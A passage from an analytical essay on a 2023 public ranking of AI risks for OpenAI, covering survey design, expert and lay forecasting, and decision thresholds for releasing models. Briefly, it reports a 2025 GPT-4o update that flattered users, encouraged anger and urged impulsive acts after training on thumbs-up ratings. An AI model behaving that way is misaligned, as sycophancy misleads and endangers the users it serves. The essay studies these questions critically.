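| 37 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with |
| 35 | AI is dangerous and needs regulating like nuclear weapons |
| 33 | Models are free to speak as they wish, as people are |
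| 20 | AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers |

The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories. From highest to lowest average score, these were oversight (5 statements), understanding (5), governance (32), misuse (19), performance and truthfulness (12), advanced AI (10), the structure of the industry (6), diversity and inclusion (14), social and economic effects (21), legality (5), ethics and behaviour (18), effects on thinking (3), wellbeing (4), access (9) and, far behind, worries about heavy-handed regulation (3). The counts add up to 166 although there were only 136 statements, presumably because some statements went into more than one category. The report doesn't explain the difference.

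The Collective Intelligence Project concluded from this that people want regulation, care more about good governance than about any specific risk, want to avoid relying too much on technology they don't understand, and worry about misuse.

Support for regulation was fairly clear, though participants seem to have wanted an ordinary kind. The call to let AI run wild lost about four comparisons in five, and a call for sufficient regulation came second. The report's claim that people "categorically" reject a Wild West goes too far, since the proposal to treat AI like nuclear weapons did almost as badly as the one to let models speak freely.

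The finding on over-reliance is weaker. It depends on what six people said at the roundtable and on one statement, which also covers the need for public understanding. People who wanted better teaching about AI would therefore have voted for the statement, as well as those who feared depending on AI. The report's summary describes the concern as over-reliance on systems that people "and researchers" don't fully understand, but the statement doesn't mention researchers. The organisers suggest testing for over-reliance as part of the "effects on thinking" category, which came twelfth of 15.

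The advanced AI category, which covers systems that try to take over or develop survival instincts, ranked sixth, or third excluding the categories about how to manage risk. Participants put it above jobs, inequality and bias, so the ranking gives little support to the idea that ordinary people dismiss such dangers as science fiction. The ranking shows how much people care about a danger compared with others, but not how likely they think it is.

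Misuse ranked fourth, but the category is too broad to guide OpenAI's choice of which harms to test for. It includes hacking and biological weapons, which OpenAI's framework tracks, but also scams, censorship and disinformation. OpenAI could not learn from the ranking whether people would prefer tests of a model's ability to help develop a pathogen or tests of its ability to help commit fraud.

### What shaped the ranking

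The prompt called for aims, and broad aims have an advantage. Hardly anyone disagrees that AI should help people and not hurt them, and that statement covers almost every specific harm in the pool. The third-placed statement covers false information, hate speech and two kinds of violence, so a voter who cared about any one of them had a reason to choose it. This probably explains part of the preference for governance over specific risks, because good governance is also a way to deal with all those risks.

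Wording may also have affected the ranking. A statement against using models to spread misinformation came eighth, while one against using them for disinformation came 35th. Disinformation differs from misinformation in being deliberate, but the public is unlikely to care so much less about deliberate lies. More likely, one statement read better or the gap arose by chance.

The statement about models that repeat what users will agree with was almost certainly meant to say "does not just repeat", so its score of 37 can be read in two opposite ways. If participants saw the statement as the report prints it, people who disliked flattering chatbots would have voted against it, and the score would reflect a wish to avoid flattery. If the organisers lost the "not" only when they wrote up the results, the score would mean that people thought flattery a minor problem.

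The organisers wrote two thirds of the statements in the pool, so they influenced every score, including those of statements they had not written. Suppose a statement on cyberattacks beats 70% of the statements about specific harms but only 40% of those about governance. In a pool with equal numbers of each, it scores 55. Without any change in participants' opinions, it would score about 63 if three quarters of the pool concerned specific harms, and about 48 if three quarters concerned governance.

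Even so, participants' own statements took all of the top five places. If all 136 statements had been equally appealing, the chance of the participants' 44 doing this would have been about one in 330. Salganik and Levy found something similar in New York, where participants contributed eight of the ten most popular ideas. They explain this by saying that participants' ideas were more numerous and varied more in quality, so they included many of the best even though the average one was worse than the officials'. OpenAI's participants contributed fewer statements than the organisers, so numbers can't explain their success. Their statements may have varied more in quality, or people outside the field may write more persuasively for each other. The winning New York idea, for example, was to ban fracking in the city's watershed, whereas officials would have written about protecting the watershed.

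Removing statements more directly affected what the exercise could show about release. The organisers removed submissions they could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They had set their rules for removal in advance, and this statement did not help them find risks to test for. But a developer can act on part of it, by not releasing a model. The statement might well have lost, given how badly the comparison with nuclear weapons did. Even so, the ranking cannot show that the public accepts the development of AI, because voters never had the chance to reject it.

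Category averages add another problem because some categories had very few statements. If a category of five statements averages 58, adding one that scores 20 lowers the average to 52. In a category of 32, the same addition lowers it only to 57. Oversight and understanding, the top two categories, had five statements each, so one badly worded submission could have lowered either one's rank. Governance came third although it was by far the largest category, which the Collective Intelligence Project considers significant. Its size does make its average steadier, but the organisers chose to write so many statements about how to measure and reduce risks, and the number of statements on a subject doesn't show how much the public cares about it.

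### Was it deliberation?

The vote was not deliberative, since the 1,000 voters heard no witnesses and discussed nothing. Salganik and Levy explain that All Our Ideas keeps the results on a separate screen from the voting because people who see what others think may follow them. That is sensible in a survey, but an assembly is largely meant to let people hear what others think and why.

Participants read each other's statements and could answer with new ones, which Salganik and Levy compare to a focus group. But the statements came without arguments, and participants never learned why others rejected theirs. The exercise was a survey with unusually open questions. The organisers call it an "alignment assembly", and the Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* explains that such processes assemble regular people online. This is a much looser sense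 of "assembly" than the one in the draft standards for citizens' assemblies.

The roundtable was closer to deliberation than the vote. One member said that she used ChatGPT daily and was becoming dependent on it, which she compared to the way GPS has left people unable to find their way on their own. Another feared that governments would come to rely on AI because it decides better than people do, and that people would lose control over their lives. A third found out during the meeting that chatbots generally do not learn directly from their conversations, so he could not teach one new traits by talking to it. Discussion can correct a mistake like this, but most of the voters had no chance to discuss the risks. However, the six members did not hear a balanced set of witnesses or agree on a recommendation.

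The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people are able and willing to take part in "complex decision-making around frontier AI". The six may support this a little, but choosing between two sentences is not complex decision-making. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization*, written by the group that supplied the voting platform, calls the ranking "defensible". The ranking is defensible as a record of which statements a thousand Americans preferred before receiving any information.

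The organisers had reasons for asking so little. Andresen reports that Divya Siddarth, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project with Saffron Huang, told OpenAI's forum that you can't ask people what evaluations they would design for a model. Huang added that the public's specific worries should count, but that experts know what can plausibly be tested. This approach gives the public a say in which harms matter and leaves the measurement to specialists. The public has no part in setting the threshold or the standard of proof, and none of the ten statements in the table proposes either.

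### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's reply takes up two paragraphs of the Collective Intelligence Project's report. The company said it had attended the roundtable and sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, though the report doesn't say whether those users' votes entered the ranking. It agreed that over-reliance needed "more thorough evaluation", noted that it had already discussed the risk when it released GPT-4, and said it was committed to research and partnerships that followed the recommendations. It also mentioned its grants for democratic input, which, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, went to ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants. Those teams worked on rules for how AI systems behave, not on criteria for releasing them. The reply doesn't include a test or a deadline, and it doesn't mention release criteria.

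The report had made six recommendations: monitor models after release, create tests for over-reliance, show that usage policies are enforced, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology better and set up more forums for public input. Only the second involves a new test of the models, and OpenAI's record on it can be traced over two years.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response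 and released the update. It started to withdraw it three days later. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the ratings, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*.

Nearly two years after the ranking, OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work had not "yet become part of the deployment process". Citing the incident, the company then changed its release criteria, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly.

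Later that year, on 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the test for emotional reliance would be part of the standard safety tests for future models. The test uses an AI model to grade whether the model being tested breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the version of GPT-5 from 15 August scored 0.507 and the one from 3 October scored 0.976, where 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI had built the test from cases that its models handled badly, so the August score does not mean that half of ordinary conversations went wrong. The test did not exist when the August version launched. Neither document sets a score a model must reach before release.

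The over-reliance that the public ranked as its top concern differs from the reliance OpenAI was testing for. The Collective Intelligence Project, after listening to participants, defined over-reliance as leaving decisions to AI, accepting its answers uncritically and neglecting other sources. OpenAI was testing for attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The statement closest to OpenAI's concern, about chatbots as friends and romantic partners, was among the five lowest in the ranking, so a company that followed the public's order would have left this test until nearly the end.

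OpenAI's own account suggests other causes. The company says it finds and measures such problems through tests, user research and data from real conversations, and it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. It credits more than 170 clinicians with helping to improve the model's answers, but does not mention the ranking or the roundtable. In May it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The incident and this change in use are a much more likely explanation for the test than a survey from 2023.

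The exercise could still have had an indirect influence. Lama Ahmad, who worked on it for OpenAI, also led the company's red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses) and its outside assessments, according to OpenAI. She could have passed on what she heard to the people who design tests, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that she did.

OpenAI's criteria moved away from the ranking in one respect. Participants ranked the statement on misinformation eighth, yet OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Misinformation and persuasion overlap only in part, and OpenAI can still restrict misinformation through its usage rules. But a company that used the ranking to set its release criteria would have had to explain that decision to participants.

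## Can a public ranking of risks be read as a forecast?

Unlike a forecast, a ranking of risks doesn't state how likely a defined event is to happen by a given date. People may rank one harm above another because it seems more likely, but also because it would be worse, would fall on people who never agreed to the danger, or could still be prevented. Participants in the 2023 ranking for OpenAI could choose between aims without having any view on what AI systems will do.

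Suppose harm A has a 30% chance of happening and a severity of 1, while harm B has a 0.1% chance and a severity of 1,000. Suppose also that precautions would halve the chance of A but cut the chance of B by only a twentieth.

| Basis for ranking | Harm A | Harm B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30% | 0.1% | A |
| Severity if it happens | 1 | 1,000 | B |
| Expected harm (likelihood × severity) | 0.3 | 1.0 | B |
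| Expected harm that precautions would prevent | 0.15 | 0.05 | A |

Four people could agree on every number in this table and still split two against two over which harm comes first.

Inferring probabilities from the order is harder still. Even if everyone ranked by expected harm and agreed that B was 1,000 times as severe as A, putting B first would show only that B's probability was more than a thousandth of A's. B could be 900 times less likely than A or 900 times more likely. In practice, nobody knows what severities the participants had in mind, or how many of them considered severity at all.

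Researchers who want probabilities therefore have to ask for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity by late 2030. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) tied with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be partly chance, but a ranking by average severity would have hidden it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) similarly asked academic AI experts and the public to rate 71 short scenarios separately for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

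### Asking people which danger is likelier

A wiki-survey might produce a forecast if participants were asked to choose the more likely of two harms instead of the more important one. Psychologists tried something very similar in the 1970s, using dangers whose relative likelihood was known.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, showed people 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. One group was 111 students in Oregon, and the other was 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered among the best-informed people in town.

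The students picked the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups could generally tell which cause was more common if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some severe mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. They did know that asthma was deadlier than botulism, but on average they thought it was one and a half times as deadly, when it was over 900 times as deadly.

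The participants' answers were also very consistent. If someone thought accidents killed more people than strokes, and strokes more than emphysema, she nearly always thought accidents killed more than emphysema. The typical participant passed 17 of 18 such checks. People can therefore hold a stable and coherent ranking of dangers that is wrong in important places, and a wiki-survey with a clear result may only have recorded such a ranking.

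When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked other students to estimate the number of deaths directly, the students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as all diseases, although diseases killed 15 times as many. In a further experiment, the researchers showed two groups earlier answers that had been badly wrong and asked for better ones. They told only one group how news coverage and vivid memories can distort judgement, but the warning didn't help. On average, 53.8% of the warned group improved on the old answers, against 52.4% of the other group.

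The participants still had some knowledge of the risks. Their estimates rose with the true numbers of deaths, and predicted them better than newspaper coverage or the participants' own acquaintance with victims did. But they were judging dangers that kill people every year or had done so in living memory. There are no annual death figures for AI-assisted attacks on power stations against which to check an estimate.

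The cause of the errors is now in dispute. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and that newspapers make some examples too easy to recall. The newspaper they examined reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. The Technical University of Munich (2024) announced that research by its psychologist Thorsten Pachur had overturned this explanation by finding that deaths among people's own acquaintances affect their perception of risk more than media coverage does. A university's press release is likely to present its own professor's result favorably, but the dispute hardly changes the prospects for lay forecasts of AI. People hear mostly about dramatic cases in the news, and the deaths of people they know can't inform them about a catastrophe that has never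 happened.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and hazardous waste

Errors about frequency explain only part of the difference between lay and expert rankings. Paul Slovic, one of the researchers on the causes-of-death study, reviewed a decade of work on the subject in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and League members both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts put it 20th. Yet when the lay groups estimated deaths in an average year, they gave nuclear power one of the lowest figures on the list.

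Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained much of what lay people meant by risk. The first, which he called dread, covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary or unfairly distributed. The second covers dangers that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Lay people rated nuclear power high on both. Experts' rankings followed expected deaths much more closely than lay people's did.

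According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), people typically see AI as very new and hard to control, both of which tend to raise perceived risk, whereas the dangers of driving are more familiar to them. If the public ranked AI against road accidents, AI might therefore place high more because it is new than because people expect it to kill many. Novelty matters less in a ranking that compares only AI risks, as the one for OpenAI did, because all of them are new. Dread could still push catastrophic risks up such a ranking, though in 2023 the category on advanced AI came only sixth of 15.

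Organisers should not treat dread as a distortion to be removed. Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts', who left out things that people have reason to care about. Whether people chose a risk and whether they share in its benefits both matter to the argument that those affected should have a say. A resident who minds a one-in-a-million risk from a factory more than a larger risk from skiing has not made an arithmetic mistake, but the factory's engineers cannot use her ranking to estimate the chance of an explosion.

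The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) encountered this difference in 1987, when about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. According to Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, they ranked indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses) and workers' exposure to chemicals highest. In opinion polls from around the same time, the public was most concerned about chemical waste and water pollution, and much less about indoor air.

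Both rankings made sense because they answered different questions. The EPA's staff were estimating total harm across the country, and relatively few people lived close enough to a waste dump to be harmed by it. The public seems to have known this, since 76% in the polls called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to threaten their own health. Pollution from a dump is involuntary, can last for decades and is usually someone's fault, and those features may have concerned people more than the number of victims.

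The public's ranking of global warming would have been a poor forecast. In polls from 1984 to 1986, the public ranked the greenhouse effect last of 15 problems, while the EPA's experts rated it a high risk because it could harm the whole world. Most people had heard little about it, and the worst effects were decades away. The agency's powers and priorities nevertheless matched the public's ranking better than its experts' ranking, so a public ranking can influence what a government does even when it is a poor forecast.

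### Public and expert forecasts of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for actual forecasts about AI. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of correct predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of them earned the title in forecasting tournaments, and cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years. The tournaments were about geopolitics, however, so this record does not prove that superforecasters are equally good at predicting AI.

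The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Several questions used the 80% time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Another question used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

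| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which the horizon is as likely as not to reach 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's importance in 2040, on the ten-level scale (average) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
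| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The public expected AI to advance more slowly and matter less than the other two groups did, but also viewed its effects less favorably. The public's unease therefore did not reflect an expectation of rapid progress.

In the last row, two thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming relationships, yet attachment to chatbots came near the bottom of the ranking for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the surveys are three years apart and worded differently. But people may well expect a harm and still think a developer should deal with others first, so the low rank gave OpenAI no reason to think the harm unlikely.

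All three groups seem to have underestimated how fast models would improve. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came close to the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

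On this question the public did only slightly worse than the specialists. Its longer-range forecast looks much weaker. The public's median allowed about eleven years for the horizon to grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours, which is less than one and a half doublings. That could still prove right if progress nearly stopped, but the horizon doubled while the survey was open.

The groups also differed in how much their views changed. Over the nine months since the institute first asked about AI's importance in 2040, the average answer rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public. Experts and superforecasters may follow AI more closely. A public ranking from 2023 might therefore still describe people's attitudes fairly well in 2026, but it would provide very little information about models that did not exist when people voted.

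### Expert forecasts have also been too low

Specialists are better than the public at estimating probabilities on many questions, but their record on AI is not good enough for a developer to rely on their forecasts instead of testing the model.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times more likely. Most of the experts had expected that AI would not reach one critical threshold until 2030, but models had crossed it in early 2025. This is the most worrying kind of error for a release criterion, because a company that believed the experts would have had no reason to prepare its safeguards.

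The institute also checked older predictions of how well models would do on three standard tests by June 2025. Experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% chances of models scoring as high as they did, and superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. No single error is terrible, since things with a 21% chance happen about one time in five, but all three were in the same direction, as was the one about biosecurity. The sample is small, and models that improve on one test tend to improve on others, so the errors show a tendency to be too cautious but not how large it is.

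AI experts also vary in how much they know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI specialists and found that many had little exposure to basic safety concepts. Those who knew the least about them were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may have made people more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have chosen to read about it. Either way, the average expert forecast depends on whom the organisers count as an expert.

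The figures from Saeri and colleagues need similar care. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But the risks overlap a good deal. For example, an AI-designed pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The combined chance may therefore be much lower. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be no higher than 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely one. The individual estimates alone don't show where in this range the experts would put the combined chance.

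The word "catastrophe" adds to the problem. Saeri and colleagues' definition covers, for example, either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A financial loss of that size is much easier to imagine in the next five years than a million deaths, so an expert thinking of money would give a higher percentage than one thinking of lives. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

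### Are large groups wise about AI?

Defenders of lay judgement reply differently to the evidence on individual error, arguing that a group can be right even if most of its members know little, because individual mistakes cancel out. Two mathematical results support this under certain conditions. Hélène Landemore, the defender of lotteries, relied heavily on the second in an earlier book, *Democratic Reason* (2013).

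The older result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that

- the group votes between two answers, one of which is correct;
- each member is more likely to be right than wrong;
- the members' votes are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely;
- everyone votes for the answer she believes.

Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If each member has only a 40% chance, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

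The first condition holds because there is a correct answer to whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The second is doubtful, since a person who has never tested the model has no particular reason to be right more than half the time. If everyone is only guessing, a majority of a thousand people is no more likely to be right than one person, and if they share a misconception, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, only a fifth of the Oregon students knew that strokes killed more people than accidents, so a majority vote among 11 such students would have been right about 1% of the time.

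People's mistakes are also correlated. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared the errors of students and League members, after allowing for the general tendency to underestimate large differences, and found a correlation of 0.90. The two groups differed in age and knowledge but misjudged the same dangers in the same direction, so adding more people, or more kinds of people, would not have cancelled those errors.

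Hearing good witnesses makes members of an assembly more likely to be right, but it also makes their judgments less independent, because they all hear the same witnesses. If everyone believes an expert who is right 70% of the time, a panel of a thousand will also be right only 70% of the time. The forecasters who underestimated AI progress had a similar problem, because they had seen much the same evidence. Saeri's study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Anonymity discourages experts from deferring to whoever is most famous, but their answers are no longer independent by the last round.

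The newer result is about solving problems instead of voting. Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004 that a randomly chosen group can do better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. Their proof makes the following assumptions:

- everyone can recognise a better solution when she sees one, agrees with the others about what counts as better, and never moves to a worse one;
- nobody finds the best solution from every starting point;
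- for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it;
- one kind of problem-solver is better on average than all the others.

If the pool and the random group are both large enough, the random group will outperform an equally large group of the top performers. In a very large pool, the top performers are all copies of the best type, so they get stuck at the same places. The random group contains someone who can help at each of those places. Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, objected in 2014 that this result follows almost entirely from the assumptions, which make the random group large enough to contain everyone it needs and make the top performers identical.

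Forecasting what a model will be able to do does not meet these conditions. A group can improve an answer step by step only if its members can tell when a new answer is better, and nobody can tell whether 20% is a better forecast than 5% until later, if ever. A panel of citizens also may not include anyone who can correct an overestimate of a model's skill at writing exploits. Finally, the specialists would have to think alike, which is unlikely given the disagreements among AI experts.

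The result fits the search for harms better. If a night nurse explains how a chatbot could mislead someone in her job, the others can recognise a danger they had not been able to think of themselves. Specialists who trained in the same field may well miss the same dangers. This could partly explain why participants' own statements did so well in the 2023 exercise.

For numerical forecasts, Page derived a simpler identity:

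(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

The last term measures how much the guesses differ. By this measure of error, a group's average is therefore always at least as accurate as its typical member, and its advantage grows as the guesses differ more. But suppose a model has a time horizon of 10 hours, and three people had guessed 2, 4 and 6. Their average guess is 4, with a squared error of 36. The average squared error of the individuals is 38.7, so combining the guesses hardly helped. Averaging removes errors that go in different directions, but most of the known errors about AI progress went in the same direction.

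### What a ranking can show, and how to inform it

A ranking can still be good evidence of what people care about. It can reveal harms that specialists have neglected and show which listed harms people want developers to work on first. The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for addressing them. People endangered by a technology they don't control may reasonably have different priorities from those who build it.

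But an uninformed ranking mixes these priorities with mistakes about the facts. People who rank AI-designed pathogens low may think other harms matter more, or they may not know such pathogens are possible. A developer should respect the first reason and correct the second, but the ranking is the same in both cases.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked out a way to separate the two. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (2001), Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and colleagues divide the work between specialists and ordinary participants. One of them, Baruch Fischhoff, had also worked on the 1978 study of causes of death, in which warning people about their biases had failed. The Carnegie Mellon method gives people the numbers instead:

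1. Specialists define the risks and sort them into categories that people can compare.
2. They choose the attributes on which to describe every risk. These include the expected number of deaths and injuries, but also features from Slovic's research, such as how many people one accident could kill, how well scientists understand the danger and how far people can control their own exposure.
3. They write a short summary sheet for each risk in a standard format, with a range for uncertain estimates.
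4. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks on their own. They also say how much weight each attribute deserves, which allows the organisers to calculate a second ranking and show participants where it departs from the first. The participants then discuss the risks in small groups, agree on a group ranking and privately revise their own.
5. The organisers report the rankings together with the reasons and disagreements behind them.

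In the example of harms A and B, the sheets would give the chances as 30% and 0.1%. If a participant believed the sheet and still ranked B first, she would be expressing a judgement about how much severity should count, not a belief that B was likely. Her weights could be checked to see whether that was her reason. Because the sheets supply the probabilities, the ranking mostly reflects the participants' priorities and is still not a forecast.

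The researchers tested the method on 22 risks to pupils at a fictional middle school, such as bus accidents and lightning. In a companion article, Kara Morgan and colleagues reported results from 218 participants. Participants' direct rankings agreed fairly well with those calculated from their weights. Different groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Participants were also satisfied with the outcome. Agreement was lower for a set of risks chosen to differ more widely in their attributes. But the participants were professional risk managers, who are used to reading such tables, so the test does not show that a panel drawn by lot would do as well.

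AI would also be a harder subject than the school. A sheet on bus accidents can draw on many years of records, but a sheet on AI-assisted weapons would have to rely on opinions like those that Saeri and colleagues collected. They give the 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities a margin of 16.9 to 26.4%, but that margin covers only uncertainty about the panel's average, not the possibility that the whole panel is wrong. To convey the uncertainty honestly, a sheet would have to show how widely individual experts disagreed and how earlier forecasts turned out, including the forecasts for the threshold that most biosecurity experts had not expected before 2030.

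## Which parts of a release criterion can lay judgment justify?

A panel may learn from a summary sheet that a model has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, but its members still have to decide whether 0.5% is low enough. The answer depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad it would be to withhold a safe one.

### A simple release rule

Here, a model is unsafe if it has in fact crossed the threshold in the release criterion. Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, R the loss from releasing an unsafe model, and W the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing a safe model and withholding an unsafe one count as no loss.

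| Decision | If the model is unsafe (probability p) | If the model is safe (probability 1 − p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | R | 0 | pR |
| Withhold | 0 | W | (1 − p)W |

Release has the lower expected loss when pR < (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

p < W / (W + R)

If R is 99 times W, the limit is 1/100, or 1%. If R is 999 times W, it is 0.1%. An expert estimate of 0.5% therefore leads to release under the first ratio and refusal under the second. Two people can accept the same estimate and reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other, which, unlike the estimate, is a value judgment.

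The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) uses the same kind of calculation to decide whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and dislikes a soaking as much as he enjoys skating. The two losses are equal, so his limit is a 50% chance of falling in. He puts the chance at 20%, so he should skate.

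Only the ratio of R to W matters, so nobody has to put a price on a life. Organisers could ask panel members how many safe models they would hold back to prevent the release of one unsafe model. Among 100 models that each have a 1% chance of being unsafe, about one is unsafe and 99 are safe. Someone who would hold back 99 safe models to stop the unsafe one, but no more, thinks R is 99 times W.

The ratio also depends on some facts. A model that crosses the threshold may never cause a disaster, so R depends on how often such models do. If one in 100 led to an attack 9,900 times as bad as withholding a safe model, R would be 99 times W, but only experts could estimate that frequency. W also depends on the alternative to release. Suppose a three-month delay does a tenth as much harm as shelving the model for good, and tests during those months would show whether it is unsafe. The limit for releasing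 it today then falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) poses a similar problem for society as a whole. It asks what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. No such planner exists, so someone else has to supply the values.

### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

Values enter the decision because of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a scientific claim, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.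 Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a decision of this kind when it says it is "confident" that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Whatever probability its members take "confident" to mean, they are treating one mistake as a certain number of times worse than the other, perhaps without noticing.

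Jeffrey thought scientists could stay out of such decisions. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might be meant for children or for pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is free of live virus could be high enough for a vet but too low for a doctor, so a scientist who declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable will fail one of them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let users apply their own values.

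This is an attractive model for release decisions. Evaluators would report 0.5%, and whoever has the right to decide would supply the ratio. The ratio could differ between groups of users, which is one way to understand OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to approved customers.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the claim that it is 0.5%, and that this claim could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not "accept" claims about probabilities either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. An evaluator may privately waver between 0.2% and 2%,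 but she has to choose what to put in the report.

The most damaging reply is Heather Douglas's. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) points out that scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. If those choices are biased towards one kind of error, the probability is too, and people who apply their own values to it cannot correct for choices they never saw. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright 2019) likewise holds that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

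Jeffrey's proposal is still partly right. Evaluators can run their tests without deciding how bad a cyberattack would be compared with a delay in medical research. But they must make smaller value judgments along the way, and they should state them openly.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

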